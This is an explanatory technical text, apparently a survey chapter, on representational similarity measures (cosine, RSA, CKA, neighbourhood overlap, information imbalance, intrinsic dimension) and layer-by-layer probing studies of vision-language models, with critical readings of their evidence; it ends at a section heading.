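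Hidden states should be centred before they are compared, by subtracting their average over a set of images. Suppose a layer represents a red mug as (10, 1) and a blue mug as (10, −1). The first number is the same for every image, so it doesn't help distinguish them, yet it gives the two mugs a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The result depends on which images are used to calculate the mean, and a small set distorts it. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, their similarities to one another must average −1/(n − 1), so with five images, unrelated images would have a similarity of about −0.25 rather than 0.

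### Representational similarity analysis

Two layers with different dimensions can still be compared by the pattern of similarities within each. Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) for this purpose, to compare brains with one another and with models. For every pair of images one computes a distance, commonly

D(i, j) = 1 − cos(h(i), h(j)),

where h(i) is the vector for image i. Each layer then has a table of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the RSA score is the Spearman correlation between two such tables, which uses only the order of the distances. RSA therefore ignores rotations, overall rescaling and any stretching that leaves the order of the distances intact.

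*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots et al., 2024) used RSA to compare ten models with brain scans of 16 people who saw 180 words, each with pictures or in sentences. The 180 words give 16,110 distances, which are far from independent because each word is part of 179 of them. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled which brain response belonged to which word, and the correlation dropped to zero. Training a linear map from hidden states to brain responses instead usually gives higher scores, but part of the score may come from the fitting, as with a powerful probe.

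They computed RSA at every layer and compared each model's best layer, which favours models with many layers. But VisualBERT and LXMERT, which are older and have fewer layers, matched the brain data better than the newer models that generate text, so this bias can't explain their better match.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity, but it uses dot products instead of distances and keeps their sizes instead of ranking them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made it popular for neural networks. For two matrices A and B with centred columns, the linear version is

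CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent description, in *SOTAlign* (2026), may be easier to picture. Take the n-by-n table of dot products between images at each layer, write each table out as one long vector, and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching or shrinking a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that an index unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same result for every layer with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so on 1,000 images such an index would give the same result for every layer.

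An invertible linear change to a layer's representation, however, doesn't affect what a linear probe can predict, at least if nothing penalises large weights. When a direction shrinks by some factor, the probe's weight on it can grow by the same factor.

### Two similar layers, one of them without colour

The earlier toy example of red and blue cubes and balls has one image of each object, with both properties coded as +1 or −1. Over the four images, shape is s = (1, 1, −1, −1) and colour is c = (1, −1, 1, −1). Both vectors average zero and have a squared length of 4, and their dot product is zero. Layer X stores the two properties at equal size, layer Y stores both but with colour at a tenth of the size, and layer Z stores only shape.

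| Layer | Vector for an image | CKA with X | Accuracy of a colour probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (shape, colour) | 1 | 100% |
| Y | (shape, 0.1 × colour) | 0.714 | 100% |
| Z | (shape) | 0.707 | 50% |

For Y, the matrix YᵀX has 4 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is 16 + 0.16 = 16.16. The denominator is √(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 0.04²) = 5.657 × 4.0002 = 22.63, so CKA is 0.714. For Z, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is 5.657 × 4 = 22.63, so CKA is 0.707.

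Layers Y and Z have almost the same CKA with X, and their CKA with each other is 0.99995. Yet a probe with the weights (0, 10) reads colour perfectly from Y, while no probe can read it from Z. Two layers can therefore have nearly identical CKA scores even when a concept is decodable from only one of them. In a real layer, the probe's success would depend on how large the noise is relative to the small colour signal.

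The colour signal vanishes because CKA weights each direction by the variance along it, and a signal a tenth the size has a hundredth of the variance. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains this in terms of probes. If a linear readout with a penalty on large weights is fitted to each layer for every possible target, linear CKA is the average agreement between the two layers' readouts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the colour readout from Y a hundredth as large as the shape readout, so colour hardly affects the average.

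A definition based on information would group the layers differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains any information about the input that the other lacks. By that standard, X and Y are equivalent, and Z lacks one bit. RSA gives an intermediate result. Y's correlation with X is 0.87, and Z's is 0.50. But Y's higher score depends on the order of two nearly equal distances, 1.98 and 2, which a little noise could reverse.

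Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT, a text model. They took the vectors of its last layer and deleted principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the data vary along them, starting with the lowest-ranked. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components, leaving about 23 of 768, before the change was detectable with CKA. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

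An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It crossed its threshold at about 85 per cent, when the probe was at 70. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and put CKA's threshold at 99 per cent.

### Other problems with CKA

CKA can also be very low for layers that are almost identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one copies a set of vectors and moves some of them far away in one direction. If only a single vector moves, and it originally had average length, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

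√D / (n − 1),

where D is the effective number of dimensions. With 1,000 images and D = 25, that is 0.005, although 999 of the images haven't moved at all. Outliers can inflate CKA as well. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large block of seemingly similar late layers turned out to be the effect of a few dominant data points.

CKA also drops when a whole class moves. For example, if the representations of all dog pictures shift further from those of all cat pictures, the same classifier still separates them with the same margin. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), CKA fell steadily as the shift grew, while a rival measure hardly changed. Davari and colleagues trained networks to have a high or low CKA with little change in their behaviour.

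CKA is also biased upward when there are few images. For two layers filled with unrelated random numbers, it should be near zero, but the usual formula gives about p/(p + n) for p dimensions and n images. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.98 for 100 images and 0.80 for 1,000. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, but a CKA of 0.9 on a few hundred images means little without a shuffled baseline. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and an unbiased estimator exists.

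CKA is still useful. In Ding and colleagues' tests, it matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds much better than a popular alternative based on canonical correlations. It is a reasonable first check of which layers have broadly the same geometry, provided that a second measure agrees, which it may not. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), results from linear CKA and RSA correlated only moderately, although both supported the paper's main conclusion about the role of the training objective.

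### Neighbours and labels

Neighbourhood overlap looks only at which images are closest to one another. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) defines it, for layers A and B, as the average share of an image's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both:

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of the k images nearest to image i in layer A. Two unrelated layers score about k/(n − 1), or 0.01 for 30 neighbours among 3,000 images. The measure ignores rotation, rescaling and any stretching that preserves the order of distances. Such stretching does affect CKA, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the order of all distances, and so on all neighbours, and still fail a test based on CKA.

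A smaller k makes the comparison more local, and so does a larger collection of images, because the nearest neighbours are then closer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) therefore computes its layer profiles for different values of k and different sample sizes.

Label overlap compares a layer with class labels instead of with a second layer. It is the average share of an image's k nearest neighbours that belong to the same class, so it needs labels but no training. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) applied it with k = 30 to the last token of multiple-choice prompts, using ten classes per dataset. With classes of equal size, chance is about 0.1. Small classes also limit the score. With 20 images per class, an image has only 19 possible matches, so the score can't exceed 19/30,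 or about 0.63.

Palacios and colleagues also varied which letter stood for which class, so that "dog" was option A for one picture and option B for another. In three models, label overlap peaked near the middle of the network and later fell below 0.4, as the hidden states regrouped by the letter of the correct answer. The later layers may still have encoded the class. In layer Y of the CKA example, each image's nearest neighbour has the same shape but the other colour, so label overlap for colour is zero with k = 1, yet a probe decodes colour without error. High label overlap means that the class is one of the main properties by which a layer groups its images, which is a much stronger condition than being decodable.

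### Information imbalance

CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap give the same number whichever layer comes first. They can't reveal that one layer contains everything in another and more besides. The information imbalance, introduced in *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021), has a direction:

Δ(A→B) = (2/n²) Σᵢ r_B(i, n_A(i)).

Here n_A(i) is the nearest neighbour of image i in layer A, and r_B gives that neighbour's rank in layer B, with 1 for the closest image. If neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, the ranks are small and Δ is close to 0. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about n/2 and Δ is about 1.

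Suppose layer A stores an object's horizontal and vertical position and layer B only the horizontal one. Images that are close in A are also close in B, so Δ(A→B) is small. Images that are close in B may be far apart vertically, so Δ(B→A) is large. Because Δ uses ranks, it doesn't depend on scale, and it can detect nonlinear relationships, as *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) points out. The formula in that paper reverses the two layers relative to its own explanation, so the direction of the arrow is worth checking when comparing papers. The Python package *DADApy* (2022) computes both Δ and neighbourhood overlap.

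Palacios and colleagues used the information imbalance (Δ) to compare prompts containing an image with prompts containing a caption instead. After the abstract middle layers, especially in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, the caption states predicted the neighbours of the image states better than the image states predicted those of the caption states. Because Δ depends on nearest neighbours, it can miss a concept that has a small magnitude in the states, as label overlap does.

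### Intrinsic dimension

A hidden state may have 4,096 numbers and still vary in only a few independent ways. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the data effectively use:

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. This is also the D in Davari and colleagues' result on outliers. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and p if all p directions have the same variance. In the CKA example it is 2 for layer X, 1.02 for Y and 1 for Z, so it too almost misses the colour in Y.

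The participation ratio counts straight directions and overestimates the dimension of a curved set. If a layer represents the angle of a clock hand as a point on a circle, the points spread equally in two directions and D is 2, although one number determines the position. Estimators of intrinsic dimension correct for this by looking at short distances, over which a curve is nearly straight. A common one takes the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours and computes

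d = n / Σᵢ ln(r₂(i)/r₁(i)).

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than its nearest. The logarithms of the ratios between these distances are therefore small, which makes d large. For the clock hand, d is about 1. Noise at short distances raises the estimate, and having too few images usually lowers it when the true dimension is high.

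Neither number can be used to tell which concepts a layer represents. Two layers can both have dimension 10 and share no concepts. A rise in dimension between layers shows that the representations of the images vary in more independent ways, which might be due to useful new features or to irrelevant detail.

### The colour-word experiment

Sheta and colleagues used cosine similarity in a second demonstration of their toolkit, VLM-Lens. They based the demonstration on the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each test image contained three conflicting colours, for example the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. They gave each image to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the deliberately ambiguous prompt "Describe the color in this image in one word."

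Sheta and colleagues used the top ten images from a Google search for each colour, after removing duplicates, as reference images and ran them through the model with the same prompt. At each layer, they centred the reference states and found their principal components. They projected the state of each test image onto a chosen number of these components and averaged its cosine similarity with the reference images of each colour. For the blue background in the example, similarity with the blue references is a match and similarity with the other colours is a mismatch. They did the same for the written word and the colour of the letters, and plotted the gap between matches and mismatches for each layer and number of components.

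All three cues produced a clear gap, which was largest for the background, smaller for the written word and smallest for the colour of the letters. The gap appeared only with enough components, so Sheta and colleagues infer that colour does not lie along a single direction.

The evidence for the order of the cues is weaker than the evidence that the gaps exist. The background fills most of the picture and the letters only a few thin strokes, so the order may reflect area as much as how the model weighs the cues. An image search for "blue" may also return plain blue rectangles, which look like backgrounds, or pictures containing the word "blue". Such images would favour the two cues that ranked highest. These explanations could be separated by using larger letters on a smaller background, and reference photographs of coloured objects without text.

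Each colour's average similarity comes from only ten reference images, so its standard error is about a third of the spread between single images. The published plots show neither error bars nor exact values. The result is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states contain traces of all three colours, but because it covers only one model and one prompt, it is weak evidence about how vision-language models in general rank them.

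Principal components are ordered by variance, not by their relation to colour, so the inference about directions doesn't follow either. In layer Y of the CKA example, colour lies along exactly one direction, the second component, so keeping only the first component discards colour. For photographs from a web search, the largest components may well describe what is in the picture rather than colour.

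### When cosine similarity misleads

Some vision-language models generate a few extra vectors between the question and the answer and feed them back in as input, as a kind of visual scratchpad. In training, a second loss pulls these vectors towards the encoder's features for the relevant part of the image, and developers take a high cosine similarity with those features as a sign of success. *Cosine Misleads* tested this measure on five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with different versions of the second loss, using V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in cluttered pictures.

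| Variant | Cosine similarity with target | V*Bench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2 |
| Noise added to the inputs in training | 0.556 | 71.7 |
| Second loss switched off partway | 0.464 | 69.6 |
| Two-stage scratchpad | 0.777 | 57.1 |
| Three-stage scratchpad | 0.769 | 57.1 |

The correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.94. To test whether the scratchpad vectors mattered, the researchers replaced them with zeros, added noise or swapped in the vectors from another question. Accuracy never changed by more than 4.2 points, and sometimes it improved. Probes for the letter of the correct answer reached 49 to 69 per cent at the answer state, and these scores closely tracked V*Bench accuracy. At the scratchpad vectors, the probes reached only 33 to 42 per cent, when always guessing the most common letter would give 37 per cent. The second loss had evidently changed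 the model, since accuracy varied by almost 15 points, but mainly through the weights of the language model rather than the contents of the scratchpad.

The negative correlation deserves less weight than the interventions because it comes from two clusters, three variants with accuracy near 70 per cent and two at 57 per cent. Among the three more accurate variants the trend is reversed, and the one with the lowest similarity was also the least accurate. The study's confidence interval, from −0.99 to −0.61, accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of variants. A cautious reading is that the vectors can move much closer to their target while the model gets worse, so a rise in cosine similarity is not evidence that training has improved how the model uses images.

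Each measure has a question it can answer and a mistake that readers of its results tend to make:

| Measure | Question it answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Do two hidden states point the same way? | Skipping centring, or treating closeness to a target as usefulness |
| Representational similarity analysis | Do two layers rank the distances between images alike? | Treating the distances as independent data points |
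| Linear CKA | Do two layers have the same pattern of dot products along their main directions? | Concluding from a high score that the same concepts are decodable |
| Neighbourhood overlap | Do images have the same nearest neighbours in two layers? | Comparing scores obtained with different k or numbers of images |
| Label overlap | Does a layer group images by this class? | Concluding from a low score that the class is absent |
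| Information imbalance | Do neighbours in one layer predict neighbours in the other, and is the reverse true? | Treating a failure to predict neighbours as missing information |
| Intrinsic dimension | In how many independent ways do the hidden states vary? | Treating a higher number as more knowledge of a concept |

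## What changes between the first layer and the last?

In an image encoder, pictures that look alike tend to have similar vectors in the early layers, and pictures that show the same kind of thing tend to have similar vectors in the later ones. The language model combines the encoder's features with the question and produces a word. In both networks the last layer is often not the best one to probe, but for partly different reasons.

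### From colours to objects in the image encoder

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of four 12-layer image encoders, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers that a layer's feed-forward network outputs. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They kept only the labels that fitted better than the layer's average. In the first layer, colours were the most common kind of label, and one encoder had 19 neurons labelled "green". By the last layer, colour labels had almost disappeared and the number of different labels had roughly doubled. In most encoders, the last layer's labels were mainly for objects, animals and plants.

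Late layers may still contain colour information. The feed-forward network's output is only what a layer adds to the running sum, so a probe of that sum could find colour that an early layer added.

The change also goes further in some encoders than in others. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) sorted images by simple visual features, such as the warmth of their colours and the complexity of their texture. In the early layers of every model, more than 48 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours shared such a feature with it. These features mattered less in the late layers of a standard vision transformer and of ConvNeXt, but DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, and iGPT stayed sensitive to them until late in the network.

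Across the layers of a single encoder, one probe can improve while another gets worse. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, the accuracy of probes for ImageNet classes rose from 12.8 per cent at layer 0 to 86.3 per cent at layer 26. Over the same layers, the quality of pictures reconstructed from the features fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, which means that the average squared error of the pixels grew about sevenfold.

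Even for closely related concepts, probe accuracy can change differently in the last layers. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, removed the colour from pictures of 708 kinds of object and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. No kind of object appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a probe couldn't just memorise that bananas are yellow. The probes on DINOv2 reached 42 to 48 per cent at their best layers, depending on the size of the model, compared with 14 per cent for always guessing the most common colour. In all five encoders of the main comparison, probes for the object itself improved with depth. The colour probes mostly improved up to the middle layers, but in several encoders they got worse in the last few. Probing only the last layer would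 therefore underestimate what those encoders represent about colour.

### Why the last encoder layer is often not the best

One proposed reason is the training objective, since a network that learns to predict the next piece of an image may devote its last layers to that prediction. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different main cause, distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the images a model was trained on and the images used to probe it. The paper notes that earlier evidence for the first explanation came from ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data.

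One study trained linear probes at every layer of a frozen encoder with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It used 11 datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and small photographs with added noise or blur. The more a dataset was presumed to differ from the pretraining data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After the encoder was fine-tuned on each dataset, the last layers did best.

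Fine-tuning removes the mismatch, but it also trains the end of the network to predict the same labels that the probes are trained to predict. That alone could make the last layer the best, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The size of the shift is also an assumption. Odonnat and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well the fine-tuned models did on them, so a dataset that is difficult but not distant would still count as distant.

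In a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a better test. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. Across 15 encoders, the best depth moved earlier as the damage increased. Shift is the most plausible explanation because the labels and the probes' training data stayed the same. This shift is slightly different, though, because the mismatch is between the images the probe learned from and those it classifies.

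In the follow-up, Odonnat and colleagues also report that choosing the best place to probe helps more on datasets where the encoders transfer badly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation follows from their measure of difficulty, which was the last-layer probe's errors. With one version of DINOv2, that probe was 99.6 per cent accurate on flowers, so no other layer could beat it by more than 0.4 points. On Quickdraw doodles it was 59.6 per cent accurate, and the best alternative added 8.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues describe their findings as observational because the encoders also differ in architecture, training objective and data.

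The point within a layer at which the vector was recorded mattered more than the choice of layer. In 65 per cent of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset, the best point was inside the feed-forward network, just after its nonlinear step. Searching all layers for the best ordinary output recovered 32 per cent of the possible gain on average, while probing only the last layer at this inner point recovered 42 per cent.

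The vector at the inner point is a nonlinear function of the hidden state and usually has more dimensions (four times as many in a standard transformer). A linear probe there is therefore much like a nonlinear probe on the hidden state, with the encoder supplying the hidden units. This helps when the goal is a good classifier, but it complicates a layer profile, because the vector is an intermediate step in the layer's computation and the layer doesn't pass it on in that form.

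### Which encoder layer does the language model need?

Many vision-language models take their image features from one fixed layer of the encoder. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested this choice by training LLaVA-style models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on features from different layers of CLIP. Deep layers were essential for reading text in pictures, but shallow and middle layers did substantially better on tasks that involved counting, positions and finding objects. A lightweight combination of features from three depths outperformed any single layer and other ways of combining layers on nine of ten datasets.

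This is stronger evidence of a layer's usefulness than probe accuracy, because a whole model learned to use each set of features. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) reports that the default layer is often not the best for video models either, and that the connector changes how the geometry of the features varies from layer to layer. The encoder's layer profile therefore isn't enough to determine what information the language model can use.

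Training the full model can also change the encoder. Chen and colleagues compared encoders before and after this training and found that, in some models, objects and their usual colours became harder to decode from the encoder. Probes could still decode them after the connector or from the visual tokens inside the language model. A connector that receives only the encoder's output can't create information about the image, so that output must still have contained the information in a form that linear probes decode poorly.

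### One diagnosis, followed through the whole model

In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) probed 14 open medical vision-language models on three tasks: detecting breast cancer in ultrasound images, COVID-19 in CT scans and pneumonia in chest X-rays. At every layer of the encoder, the connector and the language model, they trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the diagnosis. They did this before and after fine-tuning each model on the task, which gave 84 layer-by-layer curves.

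On the ultrasound images and CT scans, probe accuracy usually rose through the encoder, peaked in its middle or late layers and then fluctuated. On the X-rays, it sometimes fell steadily with depth. The connector made little difference. In the language model, some accuracy curves dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, some stayed flat and some declined. The models' written answers were sometimes less accurate than a probe on the last layer and occasionally more accurate.

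Some of the fluctuation is probably noise. The final accuracies on the ultrasound task are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 images and a standard error of about 3 points. The X-ray labels are unbalanced (4,273 of the 5,856 images show pneumonia), so a probe that nearly always answers "pneumonia" can still be fairly accurate.

Zhu and colleagues sort the problems into four failure modes. The encoder may miss the relevant detail, the connector may lose it, the language model may fail to interpret it, and the written answer may not match what the hidden states contain. Their curves changed little at the connector, which gives little support to the second. The evidence for the first is much stronger. When they trained the encoder of ShizhenGPT-7B-VL directly to classify X-rays, it reached 88.3 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model to answer in words gave 73.7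 per cent, and a probe on the encoder's last layer gave 74.5. The encoder can evidently learn to extract information from the X-rays that training on text had not taught it to extract.

They also reduce each curve to a "feature health score", which is the accuracy at the end of a network multiplied by a bonus for improvement and a penalty for fluctuation. The bonus is larger when accuracy starts low. On ultrasound images the encoders average 104.8 and the language models 86.2, but these scores don't show which network works better, because an encoder starts from little more than pixels and has more room to improve.

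For two of the models, Zhu and colleagues compared probes on the average of the visual tokens with probes on the answer state. The answer-state probes usually did worse in the early layers and caught up in the middle and late ones, as one would expect if information about the image reaches the last position gradually.

### Yu and Lee's four stages

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, tried to find out what the language model does at each depth by changing the prompt. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and an instruction to answer only yes or no. They kept only the photographs that got a confident "yes". At each of the 32 layers, they trained a linear probe on the answer state to predict the dog's breed. The prompt was the same for every photograph and didn't mention breeds, so the probe could get the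 breed only from the image. Yu and Lee chose breeds because a probe for an easier distinction, such as animals against other things, might not be affected by small changes in the prompt.

They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to new photographs with altered prompts. They kept only the photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Expected answer | Accuracy of the breed probes |
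|---|---|---|
| Rewording: "show" becomes "feature", or "image" becomes "picture" | yes | Stable in layers 1–4, then falls (by about 40 per cent at layer 13 for "feature"), and recovers in the later layers |
| Negation: "animal" becomes "plane" | no | Stable in layers 1–4, then falls and stays low |
| New format: "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | 1 | Similar to rewording at first, rises from layer 12 to 15, then declines |

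Yu and Lee infer four stages from these curves. In layers 1 to 4, which they call visual grounding, the answer state takes in information from the image and hardly depends on the wording of the prompt. In layers 5 to 11, lexical integration, the model combines the image with the prompt's words. Layers 12 to 15 perform semantic reasoning and determine the answer, and the layers from 16 on format it. The boundaries are approximate, and elsewhere in the paper lexical integration extends to layer 13.

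LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 language model produced much the same curves, although it uses about four times as many visual tokens and was trained on different data. Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, showed the same stages in the same order but at different depths. Only its first layer was insensitive to rewording. Integration lasted from layer 2 to layer 10, accuracy under the new answer format rose from layer 10 to layer 20, and the last eight layers prepared the output.

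Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the architecture of the underlying language model. That is possible, but Qwen2-VL also has a different image encoder, tokenizer and training history. Testing only one model from another family isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

### Did the breed disappear, or did the vectors move?

A probe can fail under a new prompt even if the hidden states contain as much information as before. Suppose one direction in the answer state separates beagles, at +1, from poodles, at −1, and the probe's threshold is 0. If changing "show" to "feature" in the prompt adds 3 to every hidden state along this direction, beagles move to 4 and poodles to 2. The old probe then classifies every dog as a beagle, and its accuracy on equal numbers of each breed drops from 100 to 50 per cent. A new probe with a threshold of 3 would make no mistakes.

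With more breeds the same thing happens. If the new wording adds a fixed vector δ to every hidden state, the score for breed k changes from w_k·h + b_k to

w_k·h + w_k·δ + b_k.

The extra term w_k·δ is the same for every photograph, so it favours some breeds over others regardless of which dog is shown.

The fall in accuracy in the middle layers therefore shows that the answer state depends on the wording there, but not that the model combined the words with the image. A shift that ignores the image would have the same effect. Training new probes under the altered prompt would show whether accuracy returns, and subtracting each prompt's average hidden state before applying the old probe would remove any fixed shift. If the new probes were accurate but the old probe stayed inaccurate after the subtraction, the wording would have changed how the model represents the breeds relative to one another,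 which would be much better evidence that it combined the words with the image.

The case for early visual grounding has a different weakness. In LLaVA-1.5, the last position of the prompt holds the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every version of the prompt. Until attention has brought in much from the question, the answer state will be almost the same whatever the question is, even if the first four layers do nothing with the image. Breed accuracy above chance would show that some image information had reached the last position, but its stability under rewording would show only that little had arrived from the changed words. A probe near chance would also look stable, because it has no accuracy to lose.

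The inference works best in the late layers. Prompts that lead to the word "yes" end up with similar hidden states there despite different wording, and prompts that lead to "no" or "1" don't. The simplest explanation is that the answer state in these layers depends heavily on the word the model is about to write. It is much harder to say whether layers 12 to 15 "reason". The rise under the new answer format could occur simply because the effect of the wording fades before the effect of the output word grows large.

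### Evidence for the middle layers

*Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early probing study, concluded that the middle layers best represent the overall meaning of image and text, while the top layers concentrate on the next word at the expense of that meaning. The study paired photographs with either a correct caption or a similar but wrong one, and trained linear probes on the answer state to tell the pairs apart. The best layer was 9 of 24 in Kosmos-2, 23 in LaVIT, 20 in Emu and 18 in Qwen-VL, and it was not the last layer in any of the models.

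Kosmos-2's output fits this account. When the prompt asked for the objects in a picture without naming any, the first word was "A" or "a" over 96 per cent of the time, whether or not the picture contained a person. When the prompt listed every object except the person, the most frequent first words for pictures with people were "man", "people" and "woman". So the first word, which the model predicts from the last hidden state, may have little to do with the rest of the picture.

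Palacios and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with newer models and a wider set of tests. The mid-network peak in label overlap described earlier reached about 0.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

On four other question-answering benchmarks, the accuracy of linear probes on the answer state levelled off around the middle of the network, at about the accuracy of the complete model, while the logit lens improved only later. The information needed for the answer was therefore linearly decodable by mid-depth, and the later layers brought it into the form that the unembedding matrix turns into a word. A low logit-lens score in the middle layers does not show that the model has yet to compute the answer.

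To test which layers matter for performance, Palacios and colleagues used two interventions. In layer skipping, they copied the visual tokens unchanged from the start of a range of layers to its end and prevented the text from attending to them in between. In attention knockout, they blocked only the attention from text to image, so the layers still updated the visual tokens as usual. They measured the average score on six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is its score with the image removed from all layers.

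Skipping the first six layers for visual tokens preserved more than 90% of performance in all three models, while skipping about half of the network reduced performance to chance. Skipping a sliding window of five layers did the most damage at middle depths and had almost no effect at either end of the network. For text-only prompts, however, skipping only a few early layers made scores on language benchmarks collapse. The early layers thus appear to do processing that is essential for text but largely unnecessary for visual tokens, which an encoder has already processed.

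Comparing the two interventions also shows at what depth information from the image begins to reach the text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, skipping layers for the visual tokens and blocking attention to the image (knockout) did damage at the same depths. In OneVision-4B, knockout in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers for the visual tokens did a lot. The visual tokens in OneVision-4B apparently go through some processing of their own before their information reaches the question tokens.

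Palacios and colleagues then studied how these layers change with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. They used information imbalance to compare the hidden states for image prompts with those for caption prompts. After tuning, each set predicted the other's nearest neighbours much better, mainly in the middle layers. Other studies find some alignment much earlier, so this is evidence of where tuning strengthens the match, not of where the match begins.

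Finally, they repeated the tuning while updating only some layers of the language model:

| Model | Layers trained | Score (% of full tuning) | Training time (% of full tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All others | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| OneVision-4B | 8–25 | 100.4 | 75.7 |
| OneVision-4B | All others | 98.0 | 79.0 |

In LLaVA, 11 middle layers scored 5 points higher than the other 21. This difference probably understates their advantage, because a model can answer many benchmark questions from the text or by guessing, and those points count in both scores. The advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks where models depend more on the image (rank correlation of about 0.5).

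However, the effect of training a layer doesn't directly measure how much the model uses it. A change to one layer alters the input to all the later ones, so a change to a late layer has fewer ways to affect the output. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Palacios and colleagues moved a window of eight trainable layers through both models, the best positions were early to middle rather than at the very start, where this explanation would put them.

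### Do the first layers ground the image?

The skipping experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that visual grounding in layers 1 to 4 is necessary. Palacios and colleagues number layers from 0, so their first six layers include all of Yu and Lee's first stage and the start of the second. In these layers, no information from the image could reach the answer state, directly or through the question, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B kept over 90 per cent of the benefit of having the image.

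Both results can be true if some image information normally reaches the last position in the early layers, but the model can do without this early transfer. The visual tokens stay in the sequence, so later layers can read the same information from them. Skipping tests how well the model does without the early layers, while a probe measures what those layers contain when they run normally. The two studies also used different tasks, and an average over six benchmarks might hide a larger loss on a detailed task such as identifying dog breeds. Still, the word "grounding" suggests that the rest of the process depends on the early layers, and for LLaVA-1.5 the evidence is against that.

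The pattern is similar in a much larger model. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and measured the attention from the words it generated. The share that went to the visual tokens was high in the first few layers, dropped sharply and rose again moderately in layers 20 to 40. But the descriptions got only slightly worse when the model could access the visual tokens only in a middle quarter of the layers, so the strong early attention to the image was mostly unnecessary.

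### What recurs across models, and what doesn't

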